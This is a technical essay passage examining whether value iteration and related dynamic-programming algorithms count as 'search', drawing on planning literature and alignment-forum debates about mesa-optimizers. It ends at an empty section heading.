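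In *Dijkstra's Algorithm revisited*, Sniedovich (2006) argues that Dijkstra's algorithm belongs to dynamic programming historically and technically. Dijkstra's 1959 paper never mentioned dynamic programming, but it started from the fact that any shortest path from P to Q that passes through R contains a shortest path from P to R. This is a case of Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that after the first decision in an optimal plan, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting state.

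Sniedovich distinguishes two ways of spreading an improvement through a table. A "pull" computes a state's new value from its neighbours' values, as the Bellman update does. A "push" starts from a state whose value has improved and checks whether the improvement lowers its neighbours' values. Dijkstra's algorithm pushes. It differs from other push methods in its best-first order, meaning that it always processes the state with the lowest value next.

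That order is only guaranteed to give the shortest path when no link has a negative length. In one of Sniedovich's examples, the shortest path between two of five cities has length 7 because its last link has length −3. Dijkstra's algorithm returns 9, since it reaches the destination by a direct link of length 9 before it processes the city at the other end of the negative link. Bellman updates that keep revisiting every city would find the path of length 7.

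Earlier accounts, including Sniedovich's, treat Dijkstra's algorithm as a modified way of applying the Bellman equations and then prove separately that it works. Van Melkebeek derives the algorithm and its correctness from the equations themselves. The starting point is Bellman–Ford, the dynamic program for shortest paths in which links may have negative lengths. Its equation for the distance from a source to a place t is a minimum over the last link of the path:

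$$d(t) = \min_v \big[ d(v) + \ell(v,t) \big]$$

Here ℓ(v,t) is the length of the link from v to t. Suppose the distances to some places, including the source, are already known. For each remaining place, van Melkebeek substitutes the equation into itself, replacing every unknown distance with a minimum over links, once for each place in the network. The result is a long list of possible paths, and most of them drop out:

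- Some paths never reach a place with a known distance, however many times the equation is expanded. They have so many links that they must visit some place twice. Going round in a circle can't shorten a path when no length is negative, so these paths can be ignored.
- Other paths leave the known places and then pass through several unknown ones. Each is at least as long as the part of it that stops at the first unknown place.
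- What remains are paths that go one link beyond the known places. The shortest of these gives the next distance, and Dijkstra's algorithm picks the same one.

Dijkstra's algorithm and value iteration solve the same equation and share a basic operation. Each adds the cost of one step to a stored value, compares the sum with the alternatives, and keeps the lowest. If the algorithms shared only the equation, these derivations would be weak evidence. Sniedovich stresses that the equation is not an algorithm, and notes that linear programming, which works quite differently, can also solve shortest-path problems. But given the shared operation, if Dijkstra's algorithm is search, it is hard to see why making the same comparisons in a less efficient order would not be.

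### One framework for several kinds of search

In the early 1980s, some researchers tried to describe many search algorithms as versions of a single procedure. *A General Paradigm for A.I. Search Procedures* (Nau, Kumar and Kanal, 1982) used a general form of branch and bound. The procedure starts with the set of all complete solutions, without listing them. It repeatedly selects a set, splits it into smaller ones, and discards sets as long as at least one remaining set contains an optimal solution. It stops when a single solution is left.

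Nau and colleagues show that A\* fits this description. A\* is a search algorithm that keeps a list of partial paths from the start and always extends the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. In their version, each partial path stands for the set of all complete routes that begin with it. When two partial paths end at the same place, A\* drops the higher-cost one and so rules out, without listing them, all the complete routes that begin with it.

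Nau and colleagues don't discuss value iteration, but the minimum in a Bellman update rules out plans in a similar way. When an agent in some cell compares going up with going right, each action's total is the cost of the best plan that begins with it. If going up has the lower total, the update has ruled out every plan that begins by going right. So never writing out a complete plan to score doesn't clearly separate value iteration from A\*.

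In *The Composite Decision Process*, Kumar and Kanal (1983) call their model a "unifying formulation of search procedures" and use it to relate heuristic search, dynamic programming, and branch and bound. According to Kuroiwa and Beck (2024), in *Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming*, the model is based on a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a string of symbols.

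A grammar can describe a planning problem such as the 3×3 grid. Each cell has a symbol. One rule replaces the symbol for the start with the word "up" and the symbol for the cell above, at a cost of 1. Similar rules cover the other moves, and a final rule removes the symbol for the goal at no cost. Applying the rules until no cell symbols are left produces a plan, whose cost is the sum of the costs of the rules applied. A grammar can also have rules that replace one symbol with several, which is useful when a problem breaks into parts that each need a solution.

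The total cost of applying a rule to a symbol is then the rule's own cost plus the lowest costs of the symbols it produces. The lowest cost obtainable from the symbol is the smallest of these totals, which has the same form as the Bellman equation. Tree search starts from the symbol for the whole problem and expands it, while value iteration computes the costs of all the symbols together, with correct values spreading from the goal.

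*New insights into the relationships among branch and bound, dynamic programming and heuristic search procedures*, a conference summary, applies the model to state-space search, problems that split into subproblems, and game trees. The algorithms it relates include A\* and alpha-beta, the classic method for cutting branches from a chess program's tree. However, the summary describes the optimization problems the model covers as discrete and deterministic, so the model supports calling value iteration a form of search more strongly in route planning than in problems with random outcomes.

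Kuroiwa and Beck built software that solves dynamic programs by heuristic search. A user describes a problem by its states, decisions and costs, in effect writing down a Bellman equation. One of their examples is a delivery round in which each customer accepts visits only at certain times. A state consists of the customers still to visit, the current location and the time, and each decision is whom to visit next. They tested seven solvers on eleven classes of problem against commercial mixed-integer programming and constraint programming solvers, and their approach beat both kinds in seven classes. This shows that search algorithms can solve problems stated as dynamic programs, sometimes very well. It is weaker evidence about value iteration itself, because the software uses guided search instead of repeatedly updating every state.

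Bonet and Hansen address value iteration more directly. In a chapter for a volume honouring Judea Pearl, they write that the traditional dynamic programming approach to MDPs can be viewed as a form of "blind" or uninformed search. It is blind because it uses no estimate of the remaining cost and no starting state, so it solves the problem for every state, including those an agent would never visit. They also describe a single Bellman update at an agent's current state as a one-step lookahead search.

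"Can be viewed as" is cautious, and Bonet and Hansen are explaining why heuristic search can do better, not defining search. Still, they work on both kinds of algorithm, and they treat value iteration as an unguided version of what heuristic search does. They also classify A\* as both heuristic search and dynamic programming, and other algorithms fall between the two.

### Problem in, plan out

Search can also be defined by what it does rather than how it works. John Wentworth's LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

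Wentworth was responding to Ivan Vendrov, who had argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training is unlikely to produce networks that search, because search uses too much computation and memory. Vendrov defined search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one. Wentworth thought this was too close to what he called "babble and prune", in which a program generates complete candidate solutions and throws away the bad ones. Someone planning a shopping trip first looks for a free slot in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and leaves the exact route for later, rather than imagining hundreds of complete trips.

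Wentworth argues that even A\* doesn't work by babble and prune. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes from Los Angeles to places along the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, and builds on those instead of generating whole routes and comparing them. On this view, an observer evaluates consequences to check whether a search has worked, by trying the plan and seeing if it meets the goal, but the search itself doesn't have to do this for each candidate plan.

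Wentworth also lists caching the solutions to common subproblems as a general-purpose search trick, which speeds up a search without doing much to steer it. In the discussion under Vendrov's post, Wentworth includes memoization among the tricks that make search more efficient than brute force. Wentworth doesn't discuss value iteration, but the table in value iteration caches solutions to common subproblems.

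Value iteration meets the rest of the definition too. It takes in any finite set of states with known transitions and rewards, and it returns a policy. Wentworth particularly emphasizes the ability to give a search process a new goal, or "retarget" it. In the 3×3 grid, moving the goal to the top right corner only requires setting that cell to 0 and resetting the others to their initial values, with no change to the update rule. After four sweeps, the start cell holds 4, and the agent can follow the values up, up, right and right.

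The definition may be too broad, however. One commenter under Vendrov's post objected that it seems to include lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems". Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, and that the field of AI has historically used "search" in this broader sense. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition slightly too general because it appears to cover matrix inversion.

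Wentworth's reply does exclude an ordinary lookup table. A finished table of values for one maze and one goal is useless once the goal moves, so it is not a general search process, although the procedure that produced it may be. But the reply makes search depend on how many problems a method can handle, regardless of how the method works. The commenter TurnTrout suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name, since "search" brings to mind particular algorithms such as breadth-first search and A\*. Wentworth wanted to keep that association, because those algorithms don't look like babble and prune either. If TurnTrout's name is better, value iteration clearly qualifies as a planner, but whether it is search remains open.

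The range of problems matters more for the networks than for the algorithm. Value iteration is very general. Sniedovich points out that any combinatorial optimization problem with finitely many possible solutions can be turned into a shortest-path problem. The difficulty is the number of states. Kuroiwa and Beck's delivery problem with 20 customers has more than a million possible sets of customers still to visit, even before counting locations and times.

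A network that plans on grids is much more limited, though by one measure its range is still enormous. A 28×28 map in which each cell is either open or blocked has about 10²³⁶ possible layouts, far too many to memorize, and each allows many choices of start and goal. Wentworth's example of retargeting is a path-finding algorithm that accepts any start and end point in a graph, which is close to what these networks do. But all the layouts pose the same kind of problem. Wentworth's example of general problem-solving is a colleague whose tasks included building a prototype office, handling neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad. Most of these tasks can't be expressed as a map of open and blocked cells.

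Wentworth says that a general-purpose search process need not solve every problem but should handle a broad range, ideally in some realistic environment. A grid planner is general enough to count as retargetable search within mazes, but it falls well short of general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer doesn't require this breadth. A network that could only solve mazes would still qualify if it searched through possible plans using an explicit objective.

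Wentworth nevertheless thinks that general problem-solving is the kind of search that matters when arguing that training will produce mesa-optimizers. That argument relies on varied tasks, because one compact method for solving many kinds of problem takes less space in a network than a separate method for each. Training on mazes alone might favour a compact maze planner over a collection of memorized routes, but there is no similar reason to expect it to produce a planner that could also organize a shopping trip.

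## The case that Bellman updates are not search

Wentworth defines search only by a process's inputs and outputs. Most objections to counting value iteration as search concern how it computes its output.

### No complete plan to evaluate

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov defines search more narrowly, as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one. The central examples are A\* and gradient descent, which typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems before returning an answer. The central counterexample is a thermostat, which compares room temperature with a target without evaluating alternatives.

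Vendrov identifies this sense of search with what Abram Demski calls selection. Demski's LessWrong essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process constructs an option, such as a complete set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries again. Only the option it finally returns matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and every adjustment affects what it can do next. Demski reads the 2019 definition of an optimizer as covering selection but not control.

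If the options are plans, value iteration doesn't look much like selection. Six sweeps over the 3×3 grid write 36 numbers into the table but no routes. If every cell starts at 0, the early numbers aren't the costs of real routes either. It is hard to find a step where the algorithm has a candidate plan to evaluate.

This objection works only if a candidate has to be a complete plan, but even A\* fails that condition because it extends partial routes. If partial plans can be candidates, so can the actions in a Bellman update, since each action is the first step of a plan. The update scores every action by what the agent can expect, according to the current table, if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. It then keeps the best score. On AXRP, Hubinger included actions among the things an optimizer might search through, though the 2019 paper's list doesn't name them.

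Demski's treatment of game-playing programs also favours the looser reading. A chess program can't measure a move's quality directly, because that would mean playing out an enormous number of games, so it relies on a tree with rough estimates at the tips. Demski still places this "solidly" on the selection side. The essay doesn't discuss value iteration, which also scores a move by the best that can follow it. After k sweeps, its scores equal those of a tree of depth k.

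A reader of Wentworth's post asked whether solving the subproblems in a search still involves generating options and throwing most of them away. Wentworth replied that this is fine once a subproblem is small, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. Value iteration fits that description well, because it tries all four moves within each state but never generates whole routes.

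But if single actions count as candidates, an image classifier would seem to search too, since it also scores a list of options and outputs the one with the highest score. Oliver Sourbut accepts something like this in *Deliberation Everywhere*, writing that reinforcement learning agents choosing from a fixed list of actions deliberate "in a very basic way", and that one could make a similar case for some classifiers. Anyone who finds this too generous can also require that the scores come from comparing further options. Classifiers don't normally meet this condition, but value iteration does from the second sweep onwards, because the values it reads are the results of earlier comparisons.

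### Solving equations

Vendrov gives Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a system of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them, as an example of optimization without search. It computes the answer without evaluating any possibilities, so Vendrov finds it strange to call it a search algorithm. Matrix inversion can similarly solve least squares, finding the best-fitting line through a set of points in one calculation. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Sourbut calls this a powerful heuristic, meaning a method that goes straight to a good answer, but not search.

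Sourbut's own test is whether a process weighs proposals. *Deliberation Everywhere* divides a decision into proposing options, promoting some and demoting others, and acting on the result. A process that only ever has one proposal is a "reaction". On this account, a step of gradient descent is a reaction, because the gradient gives exactly one direction. Sourbut and Vendrov therefore disagree about gradient descent, though they agree about solving linear equations.

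Part of what value iteration does is solving linear equations. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, so it has no choices to make. Let R be the list of immediate rewards, one for each state, and let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the chance that the policy takes the agent from s to s′. The Bellman update then has no maximum:

$$V_{n+1} = R + \gamma P V_n$$

Once the values stop changing, the same V appears on both sides, so V = R + γPV. Collecting the terms in V gives:

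$$(I - \gamma P)V = R$$

Here I is the identity matrix. This is a system of linear equations, one per state, whose unknowns are the states' values. With γ below 1 it has exactly one solution, and Gauss–Jordan elimination finds it without any sweeps.

The sweeps themselves are a textbook way of solving such a system. Richardson's method solves Ax = b by starting with a guess and repeatedly adding some multiple α of the remaining error:

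$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\,(b - A x_n)$$

With A = I − γP, b = R and α = 1, the right-hand side simplifies to R + γPxₙ, which is the fixed-policy update. In *Inexact Policy Iteration Methods for Large-Scale Markov Decision Processes*, Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2024) study several linear solvers that can replace these sweeps. They prove that the sweeps do not have the best convergence rate for a certain class of MDPs, and find that other solvers can be much faster. *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration* (2019) mentions variants of value iteration named Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel, after two classic methods for linear systems. The in-place version is a Gauss–Seidel variant.

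In Helmert and Röger's grid, value iteration took about twenty sweeps to reach 4.50 for the corner cell. Solving V = 1 + 0.6V + 0.4 × 2 directly gives the same answer in one line of algebra, and few people would call that search. If the sweeps are just a slower way to solve the same equation, it is unclear why they should count as search.

The trouble with this argument is that it removes the maximum, which is the part of the update that chooses. Suppose the owner of a machine can either sell it for 8 or run it for one more step and earn 1, with γ = 0.9. The value of owning it satisfies:

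$$V = \max(8,\; 1 + 0.9V)$$

Each choice on its own gives a linear equation. Selling gives V = 8, while running the machine forever gives V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. Elimination can solve either equation but doesn't determine which one to solve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Bellman update as following a linear formula wherever the best action in each state stays the same, with a kink wherever a best action switches. Here the kink is at about 7.8, above which running looks better than selling. Starting from 0, value iteration reaches 8 on the first sweep by selling, switches to running on the second, which gives 8.2, and then gradually approaches 10.

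Every policy has its own linear system, so solving the full Bellman equation includes finding a policy whose system gives the optimal values. In the 3×3 grid, six cells with four actions each allow 4⁶ = 4,096 policies.

A nonlinear equation alone doesn't imply search, since a calculator can find a square root by repeatedly updating a guess. The nonlinearity matters here because it comes from comparing actions. Suppose the grid's update used a sum instead of a minimum and ignored costs. If the goal starts at 1 and every other cell at 0, and the goal is reset to 0 after the first sweep, the start cell holds 1 after six sweeps and 13 after seven. These are the numbers of move sequences that first reach the goal on the sixth and seventh moves. The sweeps still pass numbers between the same cells, but they only count routes, whereas with the minimum and costs restored they find the lowest-cost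 route.

### From one policy to the next

Policy iteration, the related algorithm that searches over policies, makes the choice easier to see. It has four steps:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Solve that policy's linear system to find the value of every state under it.
3. In each state, switch to the action that looks best according to those values.
4. If any action changed, return to step 2. Otherwise stop, because the policy is optimal.

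For the machine, suppose the first policy is to sell, which is worth 8. Running the machine for one step and then selling it would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the algorithm switches to running. Always running is worth 10, which is more than the 8 from selling, so the algorithm stops after evaluating two policies. Value iteration takes 52 sweeps to get within 0.01 of the same answer.

Policy iteration clearly meets Vendrov's definition of search, because it constructs complete policies, evaluates each one, and returns the best. It evaluates each policy by solving a linear system, much as a chess program uses arithmetic to score a position, so an algorithm can solve equations as part of a search.

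Dynamic programming is also closely linked to the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The points that satisfy the constraints form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the result until no neighbouring corner is better. One can write an MDP as a linear program whose variables represent how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each corner then stands for a policy, and a step along an edge changes the action in one state.

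*A unified worst case for classical simplex and policy iteration pivot rules* (2023) states the correspondence as a theorem. Under some conditions on the MDP, if policy iteration with a given rule for choosing what to change takes N iterations, then the simplex method with the same rule also takes N iterations on some linear program. One such rule, named after George Dantzig, makes only the change with the largest immediate improvement across all states. The more common version of policy iteration, due to Ronald Howard, simultaneously changes every state that can improve, as in the steps above.

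Policy iteration also has a description that sounds much less like search. Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)*, prove that it is equivalent to a form of Newton's method. Newton's method replaces a complicated equation with a linear one that matches it at the current guess, solves that exactly, and repeats. For the machine, the linear equation at V = 8 is V = 1 + 0.9V, and its solution is 10, the same value policy iteration gives.

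This causes a problem for Sourbut's test. *Deliberation Everywhere* classes Newton's method with gradient descent as a reaction, because each step produces one proposed update. But policy iteration also compares every action in every state, which looks like weighing proposals. Policy iteration passes the test if the proposals are actions and fails if they are whole new tables of values, and the framework doesn't specify which of these to count as proposals.

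The claim that the algorithm evaluates complete candidates is much weaker for value iteration than for policy iteration. Value iteration still chooses between actions at every step, and its table always implies a policy, which is to take the best-looking action in each state. But it never computes how good that policy is. Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues describe a compromise called optimistic policy iteration, which replaces the exact solution in step 2 with a fixed number of fixed-policy updates. With one update the result is value iteration, and with very many it is close to ordinary policy iteration. Value iteration is therefore a version of policy iteration that moves on before it has properly evaluated any policy.

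### One fixed rule in every cell

When value iteration finishes, each cell in the grid holds a single number, computed by applying the same rule to the numbers next to it, and no cell represents the route. Many physical processes work like this. In a metal plate, the temperature at each point moves towards the average of the temperatures around it until the whole plate settles, and nobody thinks the plate is searching for anything. For an agent that moves at random, even the arithmetic is very similar, because the Bellman update sets each cell's value to the average value of the cells the agent might move to next, plus the penalty for one move.

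Value iteration also has no central part that surveys the grid and decides where to update. Recent results on policy iteration show how much such coordination can matter. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) compare Howard's version, in which each state independently switches to its own best action, with Dantzig's rule, which picks one change for the whole problem. They construct deterministic problems with at most two actions per state on which the number of policies Howard's version goes through grows exponentially with the number of states.

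In these problems, the actions in certain states act as the digits of a binary number, and policy iteration counts upwards. For example, it goes from the policy for 01011 to the one for 01100. Each new policy is slightly better than the last. By their formula, a problem with 50 digits has 5,909 states, and the algorithm goes through about 10¹⁵ policies. Dantzig's rule avoids this. Post and Ye had already proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) that with this rule, whatever the discount factor, the number of iterations grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size, apart from a logarithmic factor.

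The problems are extreme cases, with discount factors very close to 1, and Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues found that policy iteration generally takes few iterations in practice. The results show that leaving each state to improve on its own can make an algorithm far less efficient, but not that it stops the algorithm from being search. Howard's version still evaluates one complete policy after another and keeps improving, even when it does so very slowly.

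Breadth-first search is a simpler counterexample to the argument from locality. It and Dijkstra's algorithm are standard examples of search, but their values also spread one step at a time, and at the end no cell represents the route. Programs that run these algorithms often store a pointer in each cell to the next cell on the best route, but value iteration can store the best action in each state in the same way.

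A system can search even if none of its parts do. *Deliberation Everywhere* treats the paths of foraging ants as proposals and their judgements of the food they find as evaluations. Chemical trails then promote the better paths by attracting more workers, so no individual ant has to compare paths. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *malign generalization without internal search* similarly describes ants as carrying out a search through behaviour spread over many individuals. The comparison with value iteration is imperfect, because ants physically try out different paths while the cells of a grid don't. But it does show that we can learn little about the whole grid from finding only a simple rule in one cell.

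A more promising criterion for search is whether the algorithm chooses what to work on next. Dijkstra's algorithm always takes the place with the lowest value from its queue, or frontier. A\* also uses a heuristic in the classical sense, which Wentworth describes as a way to choose which subproblems get attention. Demski writes that powerful search algorithms have "smarts" of this kind, and considers these a form of control because every evaluation uses computing time. Ordinary value iteration makes no such choice, since it updates every state on every sweep.

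However, requiring this would exclude too much. A program that tries all 4,096 sequences of six moves in alphabetical order doesn't choose what to try next either, yet it is plainly search. Wentworth calls enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences "brute force search". Demski treats checking every option and returning the best as the extreme case, in which evaluation takes so little computation that a search doesn't need to be clever. Breadth-first search has a frontier, but it takes cells in the order it found them. A frontier mostly saves work, and skipping a few useless updates seems too small a difference to turn a process into search.

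### The same numbers from a different algorithm

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so two procedures can return identical answers while only one of them is an optimizer. Under this definition, value iteration's sweeps could return the same values as a search tree without being search, which weakens an important part of the case that value iteration is search.

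In an empty room where each move costs 1, a full tree search and value iteration both find that a cell three columns and two rows from the goal has a cost of 5. A program that adds the number of columns to the number of rows gets the same answer as they do for every cell in the room, but that doesn't make the addition a search.

Hubinger argued on AXRP for defining optimizers by their internal structure. An optimizer and a set of learned rules might act the same way on the training tasks. Other tendencies of the training process, such as a preference for simple solutions, then determine which of them it produces, and estimating how simple an optimizer is requires some idea of its internal structure. Hubinger's example of misleading behaviour was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It clearly acted as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed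 that it consisted mostly of heuristics without a coherent internal objective.

The comparison with tree search matched intermediate values as well as final answers, but even that is not enough to show that Bellman updates are search. On the same 3×3 grid, with the goal starting at 0 and the other cells at infinity, consider the fixed-policy update for an agent that always follows the route over the top. It produces the same table as value iteration on every sweep, although it never compares two actions.

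Changing the map distinguishes value iteration from the fixed-policy update. If the bottom middle cell opens up, the start is two moves from the goal. Value iteration gives the start a value of 2 on the second sweep, while the fixed-policy update still gives it 6 on the sixth. This is stronger evidence than any number of matching tables, because it tests whether the procedure responds to an alternative that the old route doesn't use. The test is hardly necessary for value iteration, since the comparison is explicit in its formula. A trained network has no such formula, so its agreement with a planner on familiar maps is much weaker evidence about how it works.

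The argument from internal structure is therefore a sound warning about evidence, but it doesn't show that value iteration isn't search. Breadth-first and depth-first search visit the cells of a maze in different orders and store different things, yet both are search. To exclude value iteration, a critic has to name something that every search algorithm has and value iteration lacks. The most plausible answers are complete candidate solutions and a choice of what to examine next, but requiring either one would also exclude at least one standard search algorithm.

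Storing results in a table doesn't settle the matter either. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. But they also expect networks that can store intermediate results to be more likely to become optimizers, because storage allows longer computations. While value iteration runs, it uses its table to store intermediate results. A network that contained only the finished table, without the sweeps, would be much closer to the tabular model.

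In the discussion under *Selection vs Control*, one of the 2019 paper's authors explained why they had focused on selection. The author suspected that a selection process, given a very different input, will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller is more likely to stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this and said the group would have liked a purely behavioural distinction but hadn't found one. By this standard, value iteration counts as selection, since it can find the best routes again when the walls or the goal move.

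Demski was less sure that controllers should be left out. A guided missile may have a model of the world and an explicit target, and still steer by formulas without considering alternatives. Demski thought training might produce networks of this kind, and that they might be fairly simple. It would also be hard to prevent them by limiting the computing power available for internal search, since they wouldn't be searching.

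## The case that there is no sharp line

The arguments for and against both assume that an algorithm either searches or doesn't. Vendrov defines search as evaluating candidates, which seems to fit that assumption, but agreed in the discussion under the same post that search is more of a continuum. A program is more search-like if it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so if it maps its inputs directly to actions, so depth-first search is near one end of the continuum and a thermostat is near the other.

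Vendrov also considered a network that takes five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then outputs an action. Vendrov wouldn't call this very search-like, because the five steps contribute a tiny fraction of the optimization. The rest comes from whatever process set up the starting point and the error signal.

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, are less confident that anyone knows what the continuum measures. They write that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that the space of search algorithms seems much larger than the usual examples suggest. Most people would say that A\* searches, but there is disagreement about natural selection and gradient descent. The standard examples generate and evaluate candidate solutions, while people often search over something more abstract. A chess player, for example, may look for threats, since any successful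 plan has to deal with them. Someone who inspected a network only for complete candidate plans could miss this kind of search.

They also suggest measuring optimization in bits. A process that picks one solution out of 2ᴺ candidates does N bits of optimization, and we can then ask where those bits come from. In the 3×3 grid, one of the 4,096 six-move sequences reaches the goal, so finding it takes 12 bits. An agent that has memorized the route has all 12 before it starts. Value iteration that starts with a value of infinity for every cell except the goal has to compute all 12 from the map. Other planners can start with some of the bits.

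Asking whether an algorithm uses search or heuristics mixes up several questions. One is whether the algorithm compares alternatives while it runs, which value iteration does. Two others are how much of the answer the algorithm starts with and how selectively it chooses what to examine, and both are matters of degree.

### Turning a guess into a calculation

Value iteration can start from any finite table of values, including a heuristic in the classical sense. After k sweeps, each entry combines the exact cost of k moves with the initial estimate for the state where those moves end. With a discount factor γ, that estimate is weighted by γᵏ.

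Take the 3×3 grid again, with each cell starting at its distance to the goal if there were no walls. Only two of these guesses are wrong, 2 for the start and 3 for the cell above it, where the true costs are 6 and 5. An agent at the start can go up or push against a wall or an edge, and it compares the two using the current table:

| Sweeps completed | Value of start | Value of cell above | Total for going up | Total for pushing |
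|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With no sweeps, the agent pushes against the wall forever, like one that follows the rule "move straight towards the goal". After one to three sweeps the options tie, and after four the agent goes up. The procedure is the same in every row, and only the amount of lookahead in the values changes. The behaviour switches at a definite number of sweeps, but that number depends on the maze, and a longer wall would take more sweeps to get around.

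These guesses never exceed the true cost, which makes the heuristic "admissible". Schmalz and Trevizan (2026) explain in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that Bellman updates preserve this property. Each entry therefore remains a lower limit on the cost of any plan from that state. In this case value iteration resembles the search over constraints that NicholasKees and janus describe, since raising an entry tightens a limit on many plans without listing any of them.

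### Choosing which states to update

Ordinary value iteration updates every state equally often. Other algorithms use the same Bellman update but apply it selectively. In their textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Sutton and Barto (2018) suggest that all state-space planning methods are sequences of value updates that differ only in the type and order of the updates.

Prioritized sweeping orders its updates by how much each is likely to change a state's value. When a state's value changes, the algorithm estimates how much the values of the states that lead to that state might change, and queues them with the largest change first. It doesn't need a start state or a heuristic. On the 3×3 grid, with values starting at infinity, it can make only the six updates that change a value, out of the 36 in six full sweeps.

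In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson tested prioritized sweeping on agents that had to learn a maze by moving through it. In a maze of 4,528 states, an agent using prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 observations before 98% of its decisions were optimal, while the best competing method needed 245,000. Both could update ten states after each observation. In a maze of 117 states, however, prioritized sweeping needed 1,200 observations and the same competitor needed 900. Moore and Atkeson say that the closest relative of their method is the way A\* schedules its search. They also show that a heuristic can keep the agent from exploring large parts of a maze.

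Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) chooses states by making trips from the start. Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995) introduced it in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming*. Each trip, which can be real or simulated, goes as follows:

1. Begin at the start state.
2. For each action, add its cost to the average current value of the states it might lead to.
3. Store the lowest total as the value of the present state. This is a Bellman update.
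4. Take the action with that total, and repeat from step 2 in the next state until reaching the goal.

States the agent has not visited keep their heuristic values. On the first trip through the 3×3 grid, with the same guesses as before and ties going to the upward move, the agent pushes against the wall once, which raises the start's value to 3, and then goes up, which raises it to 4. It also pushes against the wall once in the next cell before continuing around it to the goal. On the second trip, it pushes once more at the start and then goes up, which brings the start's value to 6. Every entry is now correct after ten updates, while four full sweeps from the same guesses take 24 updates. Six of the ten updates were to the two cells where the guess was wrong.

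Sutton and Barto compare RTDP with full sweeps on a larger problem, driving a car around a bend as quickly as possible. The car can reach 9,115 states, but only 599 of them can occur under optimal driving. Value iteration took 252,784 updates to converge and RTDP took 127,600. In an average run, RTDP never updated about 290 of the states. Much of the gap arose because value iteration kept refining the values after 136,725 updates, when its policy was already nearly optimal. RTDP needed only about 7% fewer updates than value iteration to reach a policy that good.

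LAO\* comes closer to ordinary tree search. Hansen and Zilberstein developed it for problems in which a good plan may have to return to the same state, for instance because an action can fail. It begins with a graph containing only the start state. It follows the best plan found so far to states it hasn't examined, and adds the states that each action there could lead to, with heuristic values. It then uses Bellman updates to revise the values of the states in the plan, which may make a different plan look best. It repeats these two steps until the best plan has no unexamined states left and its values have converged.

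LAO\* is a descendant of A\*. Bonet and Hansen explain that an earlier algorithm, AO\*, had already extended heuristic search to plans that branch according to what happens. AO\* revises its values in a single backward pass, which works only if a plan never returns to an earlier state. LAO\* replaces that pass with a more general method, such as value iteration. It expands a graph from a starting state, as search algorithms do, and has value iteration as one of its parts.

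Schmalz and Trevizan have recently made the updates themselves selective. A standard Bellman update evaluates every action in a state, even those that look very poor under the heuristic. Their algorithm, CG-iLAO\*, starts with only the actions that look best. It then checks whether changes in the values have made any ignored actions attractive, and adds those. On many problems it considers only 40% of the actions that an improved version of LAO\* does, and on average it runs 2.8 times as fast.

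A\* is at the far end of this range. When actions are deterministic, it examines one state at a time, always the one with the lowest estimated total cost. The small grid doesn't show the benefit because almost every cell is on the best route. But suppose a dead-end corridor of 100 cells leads left from the start. Value iteration has to fill in the whole corridor, so it needs 106 sweeps over 106 cells, or 11,236 updates, to get every value right. A\* would examine at most two cells of the corridor. The third is three moves from the start and at least five from the goal, so any route through it takes at least 8 moves, while the route over the wall takes 6.

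| Algorithm | States it works on | Needs a start state | Use of a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sweep value iteration | All of them, every sweep | No | Optional, as initial values |
| Prioritized sweeping | Those whose values may change most | No | Optional, to limit exploration |
| RTDP | Those it meets on trips from the start | Yes | Initial values |
| LAO\* | Those in the best plan so far | Yes | Values of newly added states |
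| A\* | The one with the lowest estimated total | Yes | Part of the estimated total |

This order runs from least to most selective, which isn't the same as Vendrov's scale. Full-sweep value iteration evaluates every action in every state, so by Vendrov's measure it looks at least as search-like as A\*. With a perfect heuristic, A\* could go straight along a best route and would hardly need to search. Vendrov similarly says that an infinitely efficient search never considers a bad action and is just optimal control. The finished table from value iteration is a perfect heuristic. If search is a continuum, it has more than one dimension, and an algorithm can be further along one than another.

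### Search as the order of updates

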